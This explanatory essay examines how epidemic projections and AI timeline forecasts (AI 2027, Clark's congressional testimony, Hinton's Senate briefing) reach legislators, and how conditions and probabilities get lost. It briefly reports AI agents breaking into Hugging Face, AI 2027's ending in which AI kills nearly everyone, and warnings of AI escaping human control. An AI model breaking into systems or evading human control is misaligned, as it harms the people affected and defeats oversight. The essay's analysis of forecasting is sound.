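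Combining models roughly doubled the coverage, so a legislator who hears from a single modelling team has reason to suspect that its interval is much too narrow. About one outcome in five still fell outside the combined intervals, when only one in 20 should have, so the paper's abstract is generous in describing their coverage as "near target levels".

The combined model was also poor at projecting the turning points that matter most to a government. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, it projected a rise only 24% of the time. On a standard score for probabilistic projections, it did 58% better for deaths than assuming that current levels would continue. It did about half as well as the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which usually had more recent data.

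### Scoring the assumptions and the projection separately

A scenario projection can miss because its assumptions didn't come true or because the model was wrong even though they did. Howerton and colleagues evaluated the assumptions and the models separately. They first checked whether the real value of each unknown fell between the low and high values in the scenarios, which they called bracketing. They then scored only the projections from the scenario or scenarios closest to reality, excluding all weeks after a variant the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant.

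In this invented example, a hub projects hospital admissions in one state for 20 weeks, assuming final vaccination coverage of either 70% or 80%.

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Coverage reaches 78% | The assumptions bracket reality, and the 80% scenario is the closer one |
| In week 10 the 80% scenario gives an interval of 1,000 to 2,000 admissions, and hospitals admit 2,600 people | The projection missed although its assumption was nearly right, so this counts against the models |
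| In week 16 a variant that no scenario included becomes dominant | The remaining weeks don't count |
| In week 18 the interval is 800 to 1,800, and hospitals admit 4,000 people | The scenario no longer describes reality, so this says little about the models |

To score the week 10 projection, the evaluators use a formula that penalises wide intervals as well as misses. For a 95% interval from l to u, and an outcome above u, the interval score is

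(u − l) + 40 × (outcome − u)

The score here is 1,000 + 40 × 600, or 25,000, and lower is better. An interval of 500 to 3,000 would have contained the outcome and scored 2,500. The evaluators average such scores over several intervals.

Across the 14 published rounds, 19 of the 28 unknowns could be compared with later data, and the scenarios bracketed the observed value for 14 of them. Unanticipated variants disrupted seven rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began.

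| Round | Assumptions | Projections |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Delta) | Bracketed both vaccination and the variant's transmissibility | Missed the timing and size of the wave |
| 9, after 25 December 2021 | Did not include Omicron, which had become dominant | Not scored |
| 11 and 12 (Omicron) | Bracketed both transmissibility and severity | Followed the wave closely |
| 16 (late 2022) | Too much vaccination in every scenario | Performed well |

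Round 6 also exposes a weakness in the method: what counts as a model error depends on which assumptions the organisers wrote into the scenarios beforehand. Howerton and colleagues attribute the miss partly to vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and to people changing their behaviour during a lull. The scenarios didn't vary these factors, so the method counts them as errors in the models, but a modeller could just as well call them failed assumptions.

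Round 16's success may have been partly luck. The scenarios closest to reality also had the best projections in only 57% of comparisons, and the evaluators suggest that the combined model was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

The method has not yet been shown to work for assumptions about distancing and other control measures, which mattered most in 2020. Four early rounds included such assumptions, but the evaluators found no data good enough to tell which had come true. The Hub also took an average of five weeks from fixing its scenarios to publishing the results, too long for a government deciding on a lockdown in mid-March 2020. Two-part scoring would give no result for Report 9, because none of its scenarios came close to what Britain did. It would give a result for IHME's April totals, but only for deaths from infections that occurred while distancing was still in force.

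The Hub's rounds 14 and 15 informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022. But nobody ran a controlled test of whether officials understood four scenarios better than one forecast. The organisers didn't always use four scenarios. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, a "mega round" in June 2023 had six and looked two years ahead.

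### Advice from modellers and officials

In his first statement to the Inquiry, Ferguson wrote that civil servants and ministers generally understood that scenarios were not precise predictions. He also said that he had no meetings or discussions with ministers during the pandemic, so he had limited means of knowing this. But some newspapers presented the highest number on any graph to the public as a prediction, although the modellers had labelled it a scenario. Ferguson counted 15 corrections by the Telegraph to articles criticising Imperial's work.

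He says people were less likely to misread the projections that looked a few weeks ahead and assumed only that the reproduction number would stay constant. A single simple assumption may be easier to remember, though the short period probably helped too.

Two of Ferguson's statements show the difference it makes to attach a condition to a prediction. In July 2021, when projections showed more than 100,000 daily cases within a week or two, he called that level "almost inevitable". Cases peaked at just over 60,000 and fell, and he later described the remark as ill-advised. In December 2021 he told the Guardian that restrictions short of a lockdown might be enough if hospital admissions peaked at 2,000 to 3,000 a day. They peaked at about 2,900. The second statement would still have been defensible if admissions had gone higher, because he had said what it depended on.

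Holding back a number didn't work well either. On BBC radio on 12 February 2020, Ferguson avoided saying that 500,000 people might die in Britain, for fear of sounding alarmist. The interviewer calculated the number on air from the share of people who might catch the virus and the fatality ratio.

For future emergencies, he recommends teaching policymakers the underlying concepts in short briefings, separately from any particular result. He also thinks scientists who advise a government shouldn't campaign for specific policies, because they have no more democratic right than anyone else to decide them and because campaigning can damage trust. In a letter of February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation gave narrower official advice, which was to avoid words such as "established" for a model's estimate and to make clear which policy the estimate describes.

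The next table separates the advice that researchers have tested from the advice that rests on experience.

| Advice | Who supports it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give a range beside the central number | van der Bles and colleagues; Kerr and colleagues | Experiments with the public, with mixed results for projected deaths |
| Don't express uncertainty only in words | van der Bles and colleagues; Kerr and colleagues | Experiments with the public |
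| Don't dramatise the worst case | Kreps and Kriner | Experiments with the public |
| Show individual models as well as the range | *Communication* | One experiment with climate policymakers |
| Combine several models for each scenario | Howerton and colleagues | Scores from 14 rounds, for accuracy but not understanding |
| Brief policymakers on the concepts | Ferguson | Experience |
| Admit mistakes | Ferguson | Experience |
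| State which policy a number assumes | Office for Statistics Regulation | Experience, including the Inquiry's figure of 23,000 |

The last item addresses the most common mistake of 2020, but stating the policy may not be enough, since the Daily Wire stated it and still misled its readers. An experiment could test whether fewer readers are misled when projections for different policies appear side by side, with the date of the paper they came from.

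## AI scenarios presented to legislators

In 2025 and 2026, legislators in London and Washington heard various dates for the arrival of AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of mental work. Researchers often call AI at about the human level *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and AI far above that level *superintelligence*. The dates came from a published scenario, expert witnesses, and legislators who gave no source. As with the death projections of 2020, legislators needed to know whether each date was a forecast, a conditional projection or a warning.

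### AI 2027 and its most likely year

The AI Futures Project, a new forecasting nonprofit, published its first major release, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. It tells a detailed story of how AI might develop over the next few years. In its darkest ending, AI systems kill nearly everyone within hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly.

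AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) opens with the prediction that superhuman AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution, and presents its scenario as a "best guess" about what that might look like. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on past trends and expert feedback, and ran more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people. Because a best guess has to allow for what companies and governments will probably do, AI 2027 is closer to a forecast than to a conditional projection like the 510,000 deaths in Report 9.

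A single detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. To take an invented example, if a story contains ten events, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A legislator who treats the whole story as one prediction will probably see it fail, even if the general direction is right.

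The year in the title is when AGI arrives in the story. In a footnote, the authors wrote that the story showed "something like our mode" and that their median date for AGI was somewhat later. The *mode* is the most likely year, and the *median* is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. Her mode is 2027, although she gives that year only an 18% chance. Her median is 2030, when the running total reaches 57%.

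Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, was more candid in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median estimate for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team worked on the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that almost nobody associated with the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as in the story.

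Readers who saw only the headlines could not have known this. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the line "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, urged policymakers to absorb the scenario and warned of potential catastrophe "in just two years". The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), published in launch week, described "a detailed fictional scenario" and reported that the authors expected AI to surpass human level in two to three years, which was close to Kokotajlo's own view. The authors share responsibility for the misreading because they put a year in the title and "We predict" in the first sentence, but left the difference between mode and median to a footnote.

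That difference caused confusion again when the authors published new dates. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of their correction, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared the old modes with the new medians. The authors said they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. With the invented numbers above, a reporter who compared 2027 with 2030 would report a three-year delay, although the forecaster hadn't changed any probabilities. People made a similar mistake with the claimed cut from 500,000 to 20,000 deaths. The authors' estimates had moved since April 2025, so the newspapers were right to report a change, but they measured it wrongly.

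### The House of Lords, January and February 2026

On 22 January 2026 Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, asked how the government was preparing, given "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027". The exchange is in Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. Pitkeathley did not say how likely the risks were, when they might arise or what they depended on. Lord Leong, replying for the government, described the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and did not mention the scenario. Pitkeathley had not misquoted anything, but peers who hadn't read AI 2027 would have learned only that it was an analysis highlighting risks.

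Peers had debated superintelligence two weeks earlier, and some offered dates of their own. Lord Fairfax, who thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech, feared that Britain had "a window of only, say, five years" in which to act. Baroness Cass suspected there was less time. Both were giving warnings rather than forecasts. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), neither peer gave a source for the window or explained why time would run out.

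Fairfax also told the House that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, but gave no date and did not say whether the chief executive was assuming that governments would act. Baroness Ritchie, citing Anthropic's chief scientist, said more cautiously that if companies made AI able to improve itself without human help, that could be the moment when people lost control. Baroness Bennett doubted that such systems were coming, and mentioned a growing number of experts who think that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence.

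On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when the government thought superintelligence would arrive. Leong answered that "some experts believe" AI "could" exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The next speaker thanked him, but took him to have said that superintelligent AI was "expected to emerge" within about two years. The speaker had turned a possibility raised by some experts into a general expectation, and had roughly halved the time. Journalists and officials took about a day to distort Ferguson's evidence in March 2020, whereas this speaker misstated the minister's answer immediately and in his presence. The exchange continues in Westminster Brief.

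Another minister, Baroness Lloyd, gave peers a better idea of the uncertainty on 26 January, when she said there was "a lot of debate" about the path and pace of AI development (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise gives a range of paths to 2030, but Lloyd did not describe any of them in that answer. She added only that the AI Security Institute considered continued growth in capabilities "almost certain", without giving a rate of growth.

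### One witness and several dates

Members of the US House of Representatives heard a much more specific date on 25 June 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, testified at a hearing on competition with China. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), records five statements about timing in 100 minutes.

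| When he said it | What Clark said about powerful AI |
|---|---|
| Opening statement | It "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" |
| Answer to LaHood | Extremely powerful systems "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so" |
| Answer to Moulton | Very powerful systems will arrive "in single-digit years" |
| Answer to Tokuda | Truly powerful systems come in several years, "if we are right" |
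| Answer to Khanna | It "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" |

"Could be buildable" describes a possibility, which would not be disproved if nobody built such a system by early 2027, whereas "are going to be built" is a forecast. "Single-digit years" could mean any time before the middle of 2034. In March 2020, Deborah Birx kept the same range of 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths from one answer to the next but changed the condition attached to it. Clark changed the date itself, and no member asked him which version to use or how likely it was.

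Clark never attached a condition to the date, though he could have tied it to the power supply. He estimated that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027, and said that without energy the United States would lose the race. A natural question would have been how getting only half of that would affect the date. His fellow witnesses were more cautious about timing. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, said it was difficult, if not impossible, to predict how AI would develop, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said nobody knew when AGI might arrive.

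The date affected Congress's pending decision on whether to stop states from regulating AI. Clark said he couldn't emphasise enough how short the time was, and that without a federal framework Congress should keep the option of state action. Seth Moulton replied that he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes at the end of that week.

*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an account of the hearing in the newsletter Transformer, praised members' understanding of the technology and quoted Dusty Johnson, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of them. It reported this alarm but left out Clark's date, whereas readers in 2020 had often received a projected number without the condition attached to it.

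### Hinton's "maybe a year"

By September 2026 many members of Congress were more worried about AI. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a resigning Anthropic researcher had also "jolted awake" some lawmakers by saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

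On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing at the Capitol. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) had announced three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics; Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026, citing NBC News). He also said that AI was "going to get out of control unless we do something" and that "we need to slow down".

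His warning applies only if nobody acts. He stated that condition himself, which Fairfax and Clark did not do. But in the published quotations he doesn't explain where he got the year, how sure he was of it, or how much slowing down would be enough.

It is also unclear whether members of Congress heard the remark at the briefing. NDTV Profit suggests that they did. SBS's South Korean report *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which also relies on NBC, places it afterwards, when Hinton was talking to reporters. Fourlis (2026) writes in the Greek report *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that Hinton gave the warning on his way out. The briefing was private, so outsiders have no transcript to check, whereas anyone can look up Ferguson's answers to MPs by question number.

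News outlets also disagreed about what would happen in a year. Hinton had been asked about the time left to *act*. According to the SBS headline, people will probably lose control within a year unless there are safeguards. Mint wrote in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* that humans have a year "to control AI". These claims differ because the time to act can run out long before any harm appears. In March 2020, governments had to lock down about three weeks before the deaths they hoped to prevent. Hinton separately said that many researchers now expected superintelligence in "only a few years".

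A deadline of this kind is very hard to test. If Congress has passed nothing by the end of 2027 and no disaster has happened, Hinton could still be right that the chance to prevent one is gone. Ferguson also made a claim about missed time, that locking down a week earlier would have halved deaths, but he calculated it from a measured doubling time that others could check.

After hearing Hinton, Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke of the last few minutes in which people could meaningfully control these agents. John Kennedy, the only Republican to attend, said Congress should take the danger seriously even if its probability were only 1%. His argument depends on how much is at stake, so it would hold even if Hinton had the year wrong. Kennedy separately tried to rush through a bill to stop AI agents escaping human control, but Senator Rand Paul, who had attacked Ferguson's predictions in 2020, blocked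 it.

### Clark's claim rewritten for a committee

Clark's date is the easiest of these claims to rewrite because he gave it publicly and it is coming soon. The percentages, thresholds and future dates in the last column below are all invented, except the target of 50 gigawatts by 2027.

| Part of the claim | What Clark told the committee | A version the committee could use |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the estimate | 25 June 2025 | 25 June 2025 |
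| Condition | None | The industry gets its 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and no new law slows development |
| Chance of the condition | None | 50% |
| Outcome | Systems like "a country of geniuses in a data center" | One AI system completes, without help, half of a fixed set of research projects that each take a skilled scientist a month |
| Chance of the outcome by the end of 2027 | None | 40% if the condition holds, 10% if it doesn't |
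| Range, if the condition holds | From late 2026 or early 2027 to "single-digit years" | Median mid-2028, with a 90% interval from early 2027 to 2036 |
| What would change the estimate | None | If the best system at the end of 2026 completes fewer than a tenth of a set of week-long projects, the median moves back by at least a year |

The overall chance by the end of 2027 is a policy-weighted sum like the one for deaths in 2020:

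(50% × 40%) + (50% × 10%) = 25%

A member who heard this version would know that the system might well arrive before the next Congress ended, but probably wouldn't. She would also know what to ask a year later, when someone had run the week-long projects. The wide interval might make the claim less memorable, though experiments on other topics suggest that giving a range with a central estimate reduces trust only slightly.

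The condition in the table still combines a law that slows development with limits on how fast companies can build power stations. A committee would want these separated, because Congress can pass the law but has much less control over the construction. A better table would have one row for each policy before the committee, as Report 9 did, and would give a probability only for the power supply. Clark would then not have to forecast how the committee's members would vote.

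Someone also has to choose the research projects in advance and keep them from the companies. Otherwise a company could pick projects that suited its system, or the system could have seen the answers in training. Such a test would be harder than counting deaths, but without one nobody could say in 2028 whether the claim had come true.

### How far the comparison with 2020 holds

Epidemic modellers started with more measurements than AI forecasters. Ferguson's team could estimate the fatality ratio and R0 from data, though it had to guess how much people would reduce their contacts. Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolated from trends, but they had to rely on judgement for much more, including how rival companies and governments would behave. Tabletop exercises can reveal possibilities that a forecaster has missed, but they don't measure how likely those possibilities are.

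The outcomes in AI scenarios are also much less clearly defined. Covid-19 deaths had several definitions, but officials could count deaths under each. The Star's article called AGI "a fuzzy term". Clark described his systems as "powerful", "extremely powerful" and "truly transformative" at a single hearing, while peers spoke of superintelligence. Two people could watch the same system in 2027 and disagree about whether it fit any of these descriptions.

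IHME's critics could compare its forecasts with the next day's deaths, but checking an AI scenario can take years. AI 2027 has an advantage over vaguer warnings because readers can check its early events before the later ones are due to happen. But even if the early events occurred as predicted, that would only weakly support the ending. Two-part scoring could help if AI 2027 listed its policy assumptions separately from the outcomes it expected to follow.

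Unlike the Imperial College researchers, who could not make the virus spread faster, some of the people making AI forecasts can influence the outcome. Clark's company is building the systems whose arrival he was predicting, and it has an interest in what Congress does about them. This doesn't make his date wrong, and he may well know more about the technology than an outsider, but a committee could reasonably also ask for an estimate from someone with no commercial interest.

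AI scenarios most resemble epidemic projections in that both can change the policies they assume. A footnote in *AI 2027*, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, disclaims any wish for a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses hope that "what we depict does not come to pass". In 2020, frightening projections mostly gave governments a reason for stricter controls, but a frightening date for AI can push legislators toward caution or speed. After hearing Clark's dates, Moulton called for guardrails and an international agreement, while Ritchie Torres wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Mahnken worried more that the country would move too slowly. Publishing an early date might therefore delay the predicted event or bring it closer, and nobody can say in advance which effect will be larger.

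A projection that assumed inaction is easier to test if legislators do nothing, as Bob Seely told MPs about the Omicron winter. NDTV Profit reported that substantive AI regulation was still stalled in the Senate in September 2026. If no system like the one Clark described has appeared by early 2027, it will be hard to attribute the delay to federal regulation, though he could still cite a shortage of power.
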